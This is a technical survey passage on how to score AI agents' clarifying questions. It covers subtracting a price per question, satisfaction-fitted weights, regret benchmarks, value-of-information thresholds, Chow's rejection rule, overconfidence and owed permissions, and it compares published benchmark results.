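In the earlier airline example, the question about the seat saved $2 on average and the question about the certificate saved $15.20. An agent that asks only one of these questions has a precision of 100 per cent, a recall of 50 per cent and an F1 of 66.7, whichever one it asks. Its average turns to clarify is also the same either way, because it gets its answer on the first turn.

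Gain per question is worse than a measure that scores both questions the same. It is based on the success rate, so it scores the seat question nine times as high as the certificate question.

Requests for permission also lower an agent's score. If an agent in HiL-Bench asked for confirmation before deleting a table that wasn't part of a blocker, the simulated human would reply "irrelevant question" and the agent's precision would fall. Checking before a dangerous step would lower precision as much as asking for reassurance about a variable name.

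Evaluators could fix part of this by weighting each gap by its expected loss. Recall would then be the share of the expected loss that the agent avoided by asking. The agent that asked about the certificate would score 88 per cent ($15.20 of $17.20) and the one that asked about the seat 12 per cent. Benchmark designers would have to record how likely a wrong guess is and how much harm it would do, as well as the correct answer.

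## Subtracting a price per question from task success

Ask-F1 and gain per question both contain a price for a wasted question, but nobody chose that price and it changes with the agent's record. Evaluators can instead choose a price and subtract it openly. The result is cost-weighted success:

score = *S* − *pB*

Here *S* is task success, *B* is the burden on the user, and *p* is the price, meaning the amount of success worth giving up to avoid one unit of burden. If *B* is the number of questions and *p* is 5 percentage points, every question lowers the score by 5 points, whether it is the first or the twentieth.

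The result depends mostly on how the price is set, and a seemingly harmless choice can matter a lot. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) gives an example in a mathematical model of a chatbot that has to work out what a user wants. The user has *n* yes-or-no preferences. The chatbot asks about *k* of them and guesses the rest, getting *m* wrong, and the user's utility is *n* − *k* − *m*. One question therefore lowers utility as much as one wrong guess. But even a blind guess is right half the time, so asking about a preference prevents at most half a mistake on that preference, on average. At this price, a question is worth asking only if the answer also helps the chatbot guess other preferences. The paper uses the one-to-one price as a starting point and also tries other ratios.

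### Fitting the price to satisfaction ratings

*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed getting the price from users. It started from an earlier comparison of two telephone agents for train times. Agent A asked the caller to confirm each detail, with questions such as "Do you want to leave from Torino?" Agent B included what it had understood in its next question and left the caller to object if it was wrong. Agent A completed more transactions, but its conversations were about twice as long, and the experimenters could not tell which difference mattered more.

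Walker and colleagues score a conversation as

Performance = *α*N(*κ*) − Σ *w*ᵢN(*c*ᵢ)

*κ* measures success by how often the details exchanged, such as the departure city, match the correct ones. It corrects for lucky matches, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Each *c*ᵢ is a cost, such as the total number of utterances or the number used to repair a misunderstanding. N converts each measure to standard deviations above or below its average, which puts success and costs on the same scale.

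Evaluators have people use the agents and rate their satisfaction, then use linear regression to find the weights *α* and *w*ᵢ that best predict the ratings from success and costs. With these weights, they can score further conversations without collecting more ratings.

The paper demonstrates this with made-up data for 16 users. Only success and repairs turn out to matter:

Performance = 0.40N(*κ*) − 0.78N(repairs)

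Total utterances drop out, partly because they are almost perfectly correlated with repairs. Agent A has the higher average *κ*, 0.83 to 0.66, but its conversations average 27 repair utterances, compared with 10 for Agent B. Agent B therefore has the higher overall score, 0.44 to −0.44, though with so few users the difference is not statistically significant.

Dividing each of these weights by the standard deviation of its measure turns them into a price. In the example data, one more repair utterance lowers the score as much as a drop of about 0.055 in *κ*. The two agents would tie at a price of about 0.01 per repair, so Agent B would still win if users minded repairs only a quarter as much as the regression suggests.

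The regression assumes that effects on satisfaction add up, so the thirtieth repair lowers it by as much as the first, whether or not the caller gets the right train. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that real satisfaction data might show otherwise. Their measure of success also gives no extra credit for a better solution, such as an express train instead of a local one.

A more serious difficulty is that conversations tend to go wrong in several ways at once. A noisy line can cause failures, repairs and annoyance, and the regression may then attribute too much of the annoyance to the repairs. Evaluators would need to vary only the number of questions to learn how much each one lowers user satisfaction. Ratings also reflect only what the user knows at the time. A caller who hasn't yet noticed that the agent booked the wrong train will rate it too generously, which makes success look less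 important than it is.

The weights don't transfer easily either. If another evaluator reuses 0.40 and 0.78 for agents whose repair counts vary half as much, while success varies as before, each repair lowers the score by twice as much, even though users' preferences haven't changed. Walker and colleagues warn against applying a fitted formula to other agents or tasks without checking it.

According to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review of the field, evaluators now use PARADISE much less because chatbots have become too complex for it to assess well. Its method could still help with newer scores. For example, Zhang and colleagues assumed a value of 1 for both surcharges in their user-attention cost, but a regression on real users' ratings could estimate them.

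### Telling the agent the price

An agent can't respond sensibly to a price it doesn't know. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, therefore put the price in the agent's prompt. Their agent receives questions that may have several meanings. It can answer the likeliest one, list answers to several, or ask the user which they meant. Its score is

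accuracy − *α* × (clarifying questions) − *β* × (words in the final answer)

Accuracy, from 0 to 100, measures how much the words of the user's final answer overlap with those of the correct one. The score is accuracy minus *α* points per question and *β* points per word, where *α* is 0, 2 or 20 and *β* is 0.1, 0.7 or 5.

The agent should ask if it expects the answer to raise accuracy by more than *α*. One test question is how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's team or the women's. Suppose the agent knows both numbers, a correct answer scores 100 points, a wrong answer scores 0, and each question it asks deducts 20. If the two meanings are equally likely, a guess earns 50 points on average and asking earns 80 after the deduction, so the agent should ask. If there is an 85 per cent chance that the user means the men's team, asking raises the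 expected score by only 15 points before the deduction, so the agent should answer without asking.

Now suppose the agent gets the number right only 30 per cent of the time, even when it knows which team the user means. With two equally likely meanings, asking raises its expected accuracy from 15 to 30 per cent, a gain of 15 points, which is now less than the price. A price in accuracy points therefore leads weaker agents to ask less. That seems right, because their users benefit less from answering.

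The agent can also avoid the question by giving both numbers. If this takes ten extra words, it lowers the score by 7 points at a price of 0.7 points per word, which is less than asking would. At 5 points per word it lowers the score by 50 points, and asking is better. Someone reading on a large screen might set a low price per word, and someone listening while driving might set a high one.

Berant and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, on conversations in which one model played the user and another the assistant. For each question and pair of prices, they found which course of action scored best on average over all the question's possible meanings, and trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed it. Without averaging, the model could learn to imitate lucky guesses, which can earn the top score in a single conversation.

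They then compared the trained model with two Gemini models that had only the instructions and prices in their prompts. The table shows how often each model asked a clarifying question on AmbigQA, a set of general knowledge questions.

| Model | Price 0 | Price 2 | Price 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

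The trained model asked less as the price rose, but Gemini 2.5 Flash asked twice as often at the highest price as at zero. The newer Gemini 3 Flash also asked less as the price rose, though less sharply than the trained model. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found a similar weakness in tool use. Models given the cost of each call and their remaining budget didn't reliably make fewer calls as the cost rose.

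A description of the user may be easier for models to act on than a number. *LHAW* told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that a supervisor was sitting with it, waiting to answer questions, or that the user was a busy executive who shouldn't be disturbed. With the supervisor, it passed 64.9 per cent of the checkpoints in its tasks and gained 0.09 points per question. With the executive, it passed 56 per cent and gained 0.13. The change is in the desired direction, but "busy" doesn't specify how much to subtract per question, so nobody can say whether the agent cut its questions by the right amount.

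Even the trained model often cut the wrong questions. Berant and colleagues identified the cases in which raising the price from 0 to 20 changed whether asking was the best choice. The model made the correct change in 45 per cent of those cases on AmbigQA and 62 per cent on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial documents. An evaluator who checked only whether the agent asked less at higher prices would miss these errors.

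The experiment also shows that penalties can easily outweigh accuracy. On ambiguous questions, the two Gemini models were more accurate than the trained model (24.0 and 30.6, compared with 19.9) but had lower average scores (−15.4 and −19.9, compared with 6.6). Long answers probably explain much of the gap, because at 5 points per word a 20-word answer loses 100 points, as much as a perfect answer can earn.

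Berant and colleagues don't say what the price should be. They suggest that developers could infer it from users' preferences or feedback, and leave this to future work. The trained model behaved sensibly at prices not used in training, so a user could in principle set the price with a slider.

### Regret

A score that subtracts costs is hard to compare across tasks, because some requests can't be resolved without several questions. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, deal with this by comparing each agent with a strong reference strategy. Their benchmark, RegretBench, gives the agent an ambiguous request and up to five turns for questions. The score for a conversation is

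*R* = *U* − *C* − *P*

where *U* is 1 if the agent identifies what the user meant and 0 otherwise. *C* is a fixed price multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the agent produces. *P* adds up penalties for events such as asking something that doesn't help to separate the possible meanings, continuing to ask once the meaning is clear, or failing to answer before the turns run out.

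Regret is the reference planner's score minus the agent's. Normalised regret divides this by the most that asking could have added:

normalised regret = (*R*_reference − *R*_agent) / (*R*_reference − *R*_immediate)

*R*_immediate is the score of the best strategy that answers without asking. Suppose the reference planner scores 0.9 on a request, an immediate answer scores 0.5 and the agent scores 0.7. The agent's regret is 0.2, and its normalised regret is 0.5 because the agent achieved half of the possible improvement. An agent with a normalised regret above 1 would have scored higher by answering immediately.

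The table shows five of the 16 configurations that Ta and colleagues tested on general knowledge questions with a cooperative simulated user.

| Model | Success | Questioning turns | Token cost | Score | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.140 | 0.659 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.113 | 0.658 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash (reasoning) | 71.1% | 1.07 | 0.114 | 0.566 | 0.75 |
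| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.219 | 0.439 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | 4.584 | −4.236 | 8.75 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout were equally successful, but Llama took nearly twice as many turns and incurred more than six times the penalties. Under this benchmark's penalties, Llama scored barely higher by asking questions than it would have by answering immediately. Qwen succeeded less often than Llama but scored higher.

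The choice of token price decides which model comes first. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded more often than GPT-4.1, but larger deductions from its score cancelled out the advantage almost exactly. With the same conversations and penalties, halving the token price would put Gemini ahead by 0.013, and doubling it would put GPT-4.1 ahead by 0.026. Ta and colleagues use one fixed price, so their results alone don't show how sensitive the tie is to that price.

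Tokens are also a poor measure of the user's time. K2-Think V2 took 3.4 times as many turns as GPT-4.1 but had 40 times the token cost, so its low score mostly reflects how much text it produced. The token cost excludes the user's replies. An agent could ask for a booking reference in six words, make the user search old emails for ten minutes, and receive a smaller penalty than an agent that politely offered two options.

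The reference planner is an unusually demanding standard. For all but one configuration, the agent's score and regret add up to between 0.995 and 0.998, which is the planner's score. The planner must therefore find the right meaning nearly every time with less than 0.005 deducted, whereas the smallest deduction for any tested agent's tokens was 0.099. The planner chooses from a list of useful questions and doesn't have to phrase them, so part of every agent's regret probably comes from having to write in sentences. Ta and colleagues caution that regret measures performance relative to their planner, not to the best possible conversation.

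The score also depends on how well the user answers. When the simulated user sometimes contradicted itself, Qwen's turns rose from 1.07 to 2.33 and its score fell from 0.57 to 0.40. Some penalties apply when a reply is vague or contradictory, which may not be the agent's fault. In a separate product search test, the best of three models had a normalised regret of 0.99 and the worst 2.01, so asking was hardly worthwhile for any of them. According to the paper, high-stakes applications may call for more confirmation than its penalties encourage.

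An answer can also be useful in later tasks. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) scores a web agent over a sequence of tasks for the same user, so learning that a traveller now prefers aisle seats can improve every later booking. The agent's net utility is the total benefit over all the tasks, minus 0.5 times the cost of asking and 0.25 times a separate cost for risk. The designers set both weights. The paper also reports regret, measured here against an oracle. An agent that asks early questions to help with later tasks would seem to ask too much at first on a benchmark that scores each task separately.

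### Charging for help instead of effort

In *Ask When It Pays*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) derived prices from data, but for a different purpose. They tested a simulated household robot that has to find one particular object, such as a certain laptop among several. To see which details help most, they had a language model rate the cues in existing collections of human navigation instructions. They then gave the most informative kinds of question the highest prices.

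| What the robot asks about | Price |
|---|---|
| Which way to go | 0.240 |
| What the object looks like | 0.182 |
| Which room or area it is in | 0.162 |
| Whether this is the right object | 0.103 |

The robot's score is 0 if it fails and exp(−Σ*w*) if it succeeds, where Σ*w* is the sum of the penalties for its questions. A successful search scores 0.79 with one question about the route and 0.62 with two. The second question lowers the score slightly less than the first, and questions in a failed search don't lower it at all.

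Because the discount multiplies success, a robot that is likely to fail should ask questions even when the expected improvement is smaller. A question about the route is worthwhile if it multiplies the chance of success by at least 1.27. That is a rise from 20 to about 25 per cent for a robot that is likely to fail, but from 70 to about 89 per cent for one that is likely to succeed.

These prices work the opposite way from the user-attention cost, which is higher for questions that are not worth asking. Both make sense for their purposes. Zhao and colleagues want to know how well the robot navigates by itself, so it should lose more credit when it gets more help. An evaluator interested in burden would care more about how long the person takes to describe a route, or whether they have to get up to see which laptop the robot has found.

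### The break-even price

Zhang and colleagues avoid choosing a price. They define utility as *R* − *λA*, where *R* is reward, *A* is the user-attention cost and *λ* is the reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of that cost. They then report the value of *λ* at which two ways of running an agent are equally good:

*λ*\* = (difference in reward) / (difference in attention cost)

In customer service, a cap of three questions cut the attention cost from 4.42 to 2.84 units per session and lowered reward by 2.8 points. The break-even price, which is the reward lost per unit of attention saved, is therefore 1.8 points. It is also about 1.8 for a cap of two, and 2.2 for a cap of one. A cap is better only for someone who would give up more than about two points to be spared a unit of attention. These figures are uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.2 to 2.4 for the cap of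 three.

The same averages determine the best limit at a given price. This table shows reward minus attention multiplied by its price, with the best option at each price in italics.

| Price per unit of attention | No questions | Cap of one | Cap of two | Cap of three | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 35.4 | 41.1 | 43.3 | 43.8 | *45.0* |
| 2 points | 35.4 | 39.9 | *41.1* | 40.9 | 40.6 |
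| 3 points | 35.4 | 38.7 | *39.0* | 38.1 | 36.1 |
| 5 points | 35.4 | *36.3* | 34.8 | 32.4 | 27.3 |
| 10 points | *35.4* | 30.4 | 24.1 | 18.2 | 5.2 |

Unlimited questions are best up to a price of about 1.7 points per question, a cap of two up to about 3.3, a cap of one up to about 5.8, and no questions beyond that. Using the same conversations, a benchmark that fixed the price at 1 point would rank unlimited questions first, while one that fixed it at 10 would rank no questions first. Zhang and colleagues show some results at a price of 3 points, but they chose that figure after the evaluation and offer it only as an illustration.

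The averages combine very different results across settings and models. Unlimited questions broke even with never asking at a price of 9.0 points per unit in the online shop, 3.7 in retail support and 1.8 in airline and telecom support. The break-even price was 7.8 for GPT-6 Astra and 1.6 for GPT-4.1. For a user who sets the price at 5 points, unlimited questions would therefore be better than none with GPT-6 Astra but worse than none with GPT-4.1. The shop's high break-even price contrasts with the result for RegretBench's product search, where asking was barely worthwhile. The two benchmarks penalize different things and simulate shoppers differently, so neither shows whether real shoppers would want the questions.

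Few people could say how many reward points a unit of attention is worth to them, so the results are easier to judge as the number of questions asked per extra task completed. Over 100 sessions, agents with no limit asked about 94 more optional questions than agents with a cap of three, and earned the equivalent of 2.8 more completed tasks. That is about 34 questions for each extra task. If a question takes 20 seconds to deal with, the user spends about 11 minutes to get one more task done, which is reasonable for booking a flight but too long for buying a carton of milk.

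### Choosing where the price comes from

Users can also state a price in money, as Horvitz and Apacible asked them to. *Bayesphone* (2005), a system that decides whether a phone should ring, needs only three such prices, one each for calls at times of high, medium and low interruption cost. Users then mark each calendar meeting with one of these levels.

To subtract a price in dollars from task success, an evaluator also needs to know what success is worth in dollars. If a user would pay $1 to avoid a question and values the completed task at $20, the question is equivalent to a loss of 5 percentage points of success. If the task is worth $200, the loss is half a point. The deduction for a question therefore varies by task, even for the same person. The amounts people state may also differ from what they would actually pay.

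| Source of the price | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's choice | Ta and colleagues | Gives one simple ranking | Can decide the ranking by itself |
| Satisfaction ratings | Walker and colleagues | Uses the reactions of people who had the conversation | Mixes up questions with other things that went wrong |
| Willingness to pay | *Bayesphone* | Varies with the person's situation | Success needs a dollar value too |
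| User's own setting | Berant and colleagues, whose agent accepts any price | Fits each user | Works only if the agent responds correctly |
| Break-even reporting | Zhang and colleagues | Readers can apply their own price | Gives no single ranking |

Break-even reporting is the best default for comparing agents because it keeps the measurements separate from a judgement about what people's time is worth. It takes little extra work, since an evaluator who has recorded success and burden for each agent can calculate the break-even price by dividing the difference in success by the difference in burden. The main objection is that people want a single ranking. Evaluators could still provide one at a stated price, as long as they also report how far the price could move before the ranking changed. In RegretBench, a small change in price could swap the top two places.

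Training is different because the agent needs a definite score to learn from. Berant and colleagues varied the price during training and told the agent what it was. This seems better than building in one designer's guess, because the developer or user can change the price later. But somebody still has to choose a price when the agent goes into use.

Researchers could estimate that number by surveying users about concrete trade-offs rather than asking them to price a unit of attention. They could ask each user whether they would answer 34 more questions to get one more booking right, then change the number of questions until the user was undecided. The answers would show how many users fall on each side of the break-even price and how much their prices differ.

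## When a question is worth its price

Subtracting a penalty for each question from task success gives an agent a reason to ask fewer questions, but the agent still has to decide which ones are worth the penalty. Decision theorists solved this problem in the 1960s with the value of information, which is how much better someone can expect to do by hearing an answer before acting. Raiffa and Schlaifer developed the idea in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Howard in *Information Value Theory* (1966).

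### From expected loss to an ask threshold

An agent that isn't sure what the user wants can calculate the value of a question in four steps:

1. For each action it could take now, average the result over everything the user might want, weighted by probability. The best of these averages is *V*_now.
2. For each answer the user might give, update the probabilities and find the best action again.
3. Average those best results, weighted by how likely each answer is. This gives *V*_after.
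4. Subtract. The value of the question is *V*_after − *V*_now, and the agent should ask if this is more than the price *c*.

In the simplest case, the agent's best guess is wrong with probability *p*, an error costs *L*, and the user's answer is always right. Acting now loses *pL* on average, and asking removes that loss. The question is therefore worth *pL*, and the agent should ask when *pL* > *c*, or

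*p* > *c*/*L*

The ratio *c*/*L* is the ask threshold, the error rate above which the agent should ask. Suppose a question costs the airline customer $3 of attention. The threshold is then 2 per cent for the certificate, where a mistake costs $152, and 75 per cent for the seat, where a mistake costs $4. The error rates in the earlier example were 10 per cent for the certificate and 50 per cent for the seat, so the agent should ask about the certificate and guess the seat.

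Answers aren't always right, because people misread questions or reply carelessly. If a request has two possible readings, with probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, an agent that acts on the likelier one loses 0.2*L* on average, where *L* is the loss from acting on the wrong reading. If a question imposes a burden of 1 unit and the answer is sure to be right, the question is worth asking when *L* is more than 5. If the answer is right only 90 per cent of the time, an agent that follows it is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, so the question saves only 0.1*L* and *L* has to be more than 10. At 80 per cent reliability the question saves nothing, however large *L* is, because even an answer in favour of the less likely reading only makes the two readings equally likely.

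The threshold also assumes that the agent has no safer option. Suppose the agent could charge the customer's card instead, and that switching the payment to the certificate later would cost the customer $2 of trouble. Paying by card would then be the wrong choice nine times in ten but would lose only $1.80 on average, compared with $15.20 for using the certificate. A question can't save more than the best available action would lose, so this one is worth $1.80 and no longer justifies its $3 price. The agent should pay by card and tell the customer. (The $3 and the $2 are invented.)

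### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow published the best rule for a program that can either classify an item or reject it, for example by leaving it to a person. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two categories. If the penalty is 1 for every error and *c* for every rejection, the program should choose a category only when its probability is above 1 − *c*, and otherwise reject the item. With *c* at 0.2, the program needs to be more than 80 per cent sure, so it should classify the item whether it is 88 or 96 per cent sure.

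Chow's rule is the ask threshold with *L* fixed at 1. If all errors are equally serious, a single confidence cut-off is right for every task. The airline agent needs different cut-offs for the seat and the certificate, since it should guess the seat at 50 per cent confidence but ask about the certificate even at 90 per cent.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of the problem in which the rejection cost, *c*(*x*), can differ from case to case. Varying the cost of a mistake has the same effect, because the decision to ask depends only on the ratio of the two costs. For example, a question that costs 1 when a mistake would cost 50 is equivalent to a question that costs 0.02 when a mistake would cost 1.

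Error costs are sometimes unknown. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) handles this case by limiting how often a program can decline to classify items from each of two categories. This resembles giving an agent a separate limit on questions for each kind of task.

### Animals and diagnoses

Early work on clarifying questions used the value of information without accounting for the burden on the user. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, trained a model on about 77,000 posts from technical help forums, each paired with a reader's question and its answer. For a new post, the model ranks ten candidate questions by how much their likely answers would improve the post. For example, if someone needs help with a setting on their computer, "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" should rank above a question about their wifi card. But some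 question always ranks first, so the ranking can't determine whether to ask anything at all.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) add the price of asking and have a language model do the whole calculation. At each turn, the model writes a few candidate questions and estimates the probability of each thing the user might want. It then simulates the possible replies, re-estimates the probabilities after each one, and works out how much better its best action would be. If the best question is worth more than its price, the agent asks it and repeats the process; otherwise, it acts.

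Dong and colleagues call the method parameter-free because nobody needs to tune a confidence cut-off for each task. This is convenient, but the designer still has to supply the penalty for asking a question and the utility of each outcome.

They tested the method on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, the agent asks yes-or-no questions to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. In another, it picks one of 15 diseases using real conversations between doctors and patients, and a correct diagnosis earns 10. In the third, it predicts which of three flights a user will prefer, and in the fourth, it shops based on a request with details removed.

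Dong and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they tuned most of the alternatives separately for each condition. The table shows Gemini's combined scores for the animal game and the diagnoses.

| Price per question | Value of information | Best alternative | What the alternative does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Stops at 90% confidence |
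| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Stops at 90% confidence |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Always asks five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Stops at 50% confidence |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Never asks |

At the highest penalty per question, the agent did worse than one that never asks. It must have overestimated the value of some of its questions, because an agent that estimated their value correctly would do at least as well on average, since it could always choose not to ask.

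The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The largest gap in the table is 1.36 points, at a price of 0.05, but an appendix gives scores of 4.05 and 3.79 for the same model, tasks and price, a gap of only 0.26. The method also came narrowly behind in three of the appendix's conditions, scoring 14.14 against 14.40 for GPT-4.1 at the lowest price, for example. The count of 18 presumably treats these as ties.

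When the price of a question rose from 0.01 to 0.05, Gemini cut its questions from 8.5 to 4.2 per animal game, but only from 7.6 to 7.0 per diagnosis. This follows the theory, since a question that is not worth its price when the prize is 1 may still be worth it when the prize is 10. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour in either task.

Two conversations show why confidence alone isn't enough to decide when to stop asking. In the first, the agent was 90 per cent confident after nine questions in a wrong diagnosis, irritable bowel syndrome. An agent with a 90 per cent cut-off would have stopped there. With 10 points at stake, the model estimated the value of another question at 0.70, far above the 0.05 penalty for asking it, so it continued and correctly diagnosed constipation after 13 questions. In the second, an animal guessing game, it stopped after eight questions at 55 per cent confidence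 and correctly guessed an alpaca. With the 90 per cent cut-off, the same answer would have taken 17 questions.

The alpaca game also shows why *c*/*L* doesn't apply directly to every question. The ratio there is 5 per cent (0.05 ÷ 1), yet the agent was right to consider stopping with a 45 per cent chance of error, because a single yes-or-no answer would have reduced its uncertainty only slightly.

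Looking only one question ahead can make an agent stop asking too soon. With 100 equally likely animals, the best first question raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 to 2 per cent, so it is worth 0.01. At a price of 0.05 per question, such an agent would never start, although seven well-chosen questions would identify the animal for a total of 0.35. Dong and colleagues' agent did start, apparently because it overestimated the value of its questions. In the alpaca game, it valued its first question, whether the animal was a mammal, at 0.26. This overestimate partly offset the error of looking only one question ahead, but designers can't count on that.

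### When the user can correct the agent afterwards

Dong and colleagues assume that the task ends once the agent acts. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, the user can sometimes correct the result. The agent, called REVOIR, compares two totals:

- *V*_ask is the expected result after hearing an answer, minus the cost of the question and the answer.
- *V*_act is the expected result of acting now, plus the expected benefit of any correction, minus the cost of making it.

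The agent asks only if *V*_ask is higher than the value of acting without asking. When mistakes are easy to correct, a wrong first attempt may give the agent the same information as an answer would, and a correct attempt spares the user the question.

In the question-answering test, the cost depends on the number of words the user has to write and read:

cost = max(0, words written − *B*_user) / *B*_user + max(0, words read − *B*_agent) / *B*_agent

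Under the main limits of 50 words written and 100 read by the user, a 60-word question with a ten-word answer incurs no penalty. A 150-word question incurs a penalty of 0.5, half the value of a perfect result. REVOIR can therefore ask any number of short questions without penalty, much as UserVille's agent can with easy ones.

On ambiguous general knowledge questions, REVOIR with a small Llama model asked 1.9 questions per conversation under the main limits and scored 0.537 out of 1 for correctness. With limits four times as large, it asked 5.6 questions and scored 0.553, so each extra question added about 0.4 percentage points. When the simulated user could also correct answers, REVOIR needed a total of two to four questions and corrections and scored 0.56 to 0.57. It was the only method in the comparison that used fewer clarifications overall once corrections were possible.

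The paper also tested a version that asks whichever question would most reduce its uncertainty, whether or not the answer would improve the result. With corrections allowed, this version scored 0.58 at best, slightly above REVOIR's 0.57, but it needed 6.9 clarifications instead of 3.6.

In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR cooked meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56 per cent of new users' preferences. A model trained specifically for the task satisfied about 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, which a rise of 0.05 percentage points in satisfaction would offset. A penalty that small can't have discouraged many questions, so REVOIR evidently asked few because it predicted that most answers would not change the meal.

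More reasoning alone doesn't seem to make models better at judging when a question is worth asking. When GPT-5.4-mini could choose whether to ask, it requested very few clarifications at reasoning settings above "low". The extra reasoning apparently went into improving its answer for whichever interpretation it had already chosen.

### A gate that chose worse questions

Zhang and colleagues got much less encouraging results when they adapted Dong and colleagues' method for customer service. In their version, the model lists up to five interpretations of what the user needs, with a probability for each, and proposes up to four questions. The gate approves a question if the answer is expected to raise the probability of the most likely interpretation by more than 0.2686.

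In the main experiment, the gate slightly raised the attention cost compared with unlimited questions, from 29.5 to 30.7 on a 100-point scale, and lowered reward from 49.4 to 47.4. The gate could block little because confirmations and suggestions bypassed it, and in the support tasks the user still received a rejected question after the agent had revised it twice without success. In a sample of reviews, 82 per cent of the best questions passed the threshold.

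In a later, stricter test with three GPT models, the gate reviewed every optional request and could block it, and the agents had the same question budgets as agents without a gate.

| Budget | Gate | Questions asked | Question value (0–100) | Reward (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | 0.94 | 78.1 | 50.9 |
| One | Yes | 0.91 | 67.8 | 46.5 |
| Two | No | 1.63 | 73.1 | 54.5 |
| Two | Yes | 1.61 | 64.6 | 50.3 |
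| Three | No | 2.14 | 71.4 | 56.2 |
| Three | Yes | 2.14 | 63.7 | 51.4 |

Agents with the gate asked about as often but chose worse questions. At equal attention cost, they earned 4.6 fewer points of reward.

The original method, from Dong and colleagues, calculates how much an answer would improve the outcome, whereas the gate calculates how much it would raise the model's confidence in one interpretation. The two are the same only if every wrong interpretation does equal harm, as Chow assumed. For example, an answer can establish whether a customer is travelling for work without changing which flight to book. Zhang and colleagues also took the gate's threshold from the average of a range of attention prices, which are in different units, and they acknowledge that the two quantities aren't equivalent. They add that their results don't evaluate the original method in its own setting.

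Still, replacing confidence with utility might not have been enough, because a better formula would still depend on the gate's poor estimates. Among the questions the gate approved, its estimates had no correlation with the separate judge's value scores. Dong and colleagues' agent had an easier job because it knew the full list of animals or diseases and the exact value of a correct answer. A support agent has to imagine what a customer might want and can easily miss the possibility that matters. The value of information is the right standard for deciding when to ask, but these results give little reason to expect a language model to estimate it well in open-ended work.

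### Agents that are too sure of themselves

An overconfident agent can follow the rule and still ask far too rarely. Suppose a question costs 1 and the agent assigns 99 per cent confidence to its guesses, but only 80 per cent of them are right. It estimates *p* at 0.01, so it asks only when a mistake would cost more than 100. Its actual error rate is 0.2, so it should ask whenever a mistake would cost more than 5. If a mistake costs 50, the agent acts without asking because its estimated loss is 0.5, but its average loss is 10, ten times the cost of asking.

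This is the main objection to relying on the ask threshold, and real models do have the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give the example of a question about a company's tax losses when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. Models often choose one reading and answer without mentioning the other. In the same study, a small Qwen model that could choose when to ask did so more often for clear questions about financial documents (41 per cent) than for ambiguous ones (33 per cent). Dong and colleagues found that their models' confidence was less accurate for diagnoses, the task with higher stakes, than for animals.

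Researchers have long known that Chow's rule has this weakness. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that the rule does not give the best balance of errors and rejections when the program's probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each category. A developer could similarly make an agent ask more readily in the kinds of task where it has been overconfident.

High stakes also leave some room for error in the agent's confidence. In the diagnosis task, a question that would settle the diagnosis would have been worth asking whenever the chance of error was above 0.5 per cent (0.05 ÷ 10). An agent that was 90 per cent sure but right only 70 per cent of the time would still have asked, because its stated 10 per cent chance of error was above that threshold. Overconfidence does the most damage when the stated chance of error is below the threshold and the real chance is above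 it.

An evaluator who judges the 99 per cent agent by its own confidence will conclude that it was right not to ask. The evaluator should instead use the agent's true error rate, which can be estimated by having the agent attempt each task several times without asking and counting the failures. The rate has to come from the agent under test, because a stronger agent that is right 98 per cent of the time should ask only when a mistake would cost more than 50 times as much as a question. The true error rate also helps identify agents that ask too often. An agent that is 60 per cent sure but right 98 per cent of the time will interrupt its user whenever a mistake would cost more than 2.5 times as much as a question, far below the 50 times that would justify asking.

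Evaluators shouldn't judge an agent's decision not to ask by the outcome of a single attempt either. The overconfident agent will guess correctly four times out of five, but if the penalty for a mistake is 50, it should have asked all five times.

Averages over tasks can mislead too. An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time over 100 tasks might always be right on 60 of them and right half the time on the other 40. If a mistake costs 10 and a question costs 1, the average error rate would justify asking in all 100 tasks, at a cost of 100. Asking only in the 40 uncertain tasks costs 40 and prevents the same mistakes. The evaluator needs an error rate for each task, or at least for groups of similar tasks.

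### When permission is owed

Even with accurate probabilities, the calculation so far can favour skipping a confirmation that the agent has no right to skip. For example, Mia Li has chosen a $255 flight and said how she wants to pay. Suppose there is one chance in 500 that she would refuse the final booking, and that booking it against her wishes would lose her the whole fare. Her answer is then worth 51 cents as information, which is too little to justify a question priced at $1. But the airline's policy requires an explicit yes, so the agent must ask even if it is 99.8 per cent sure she would agree.

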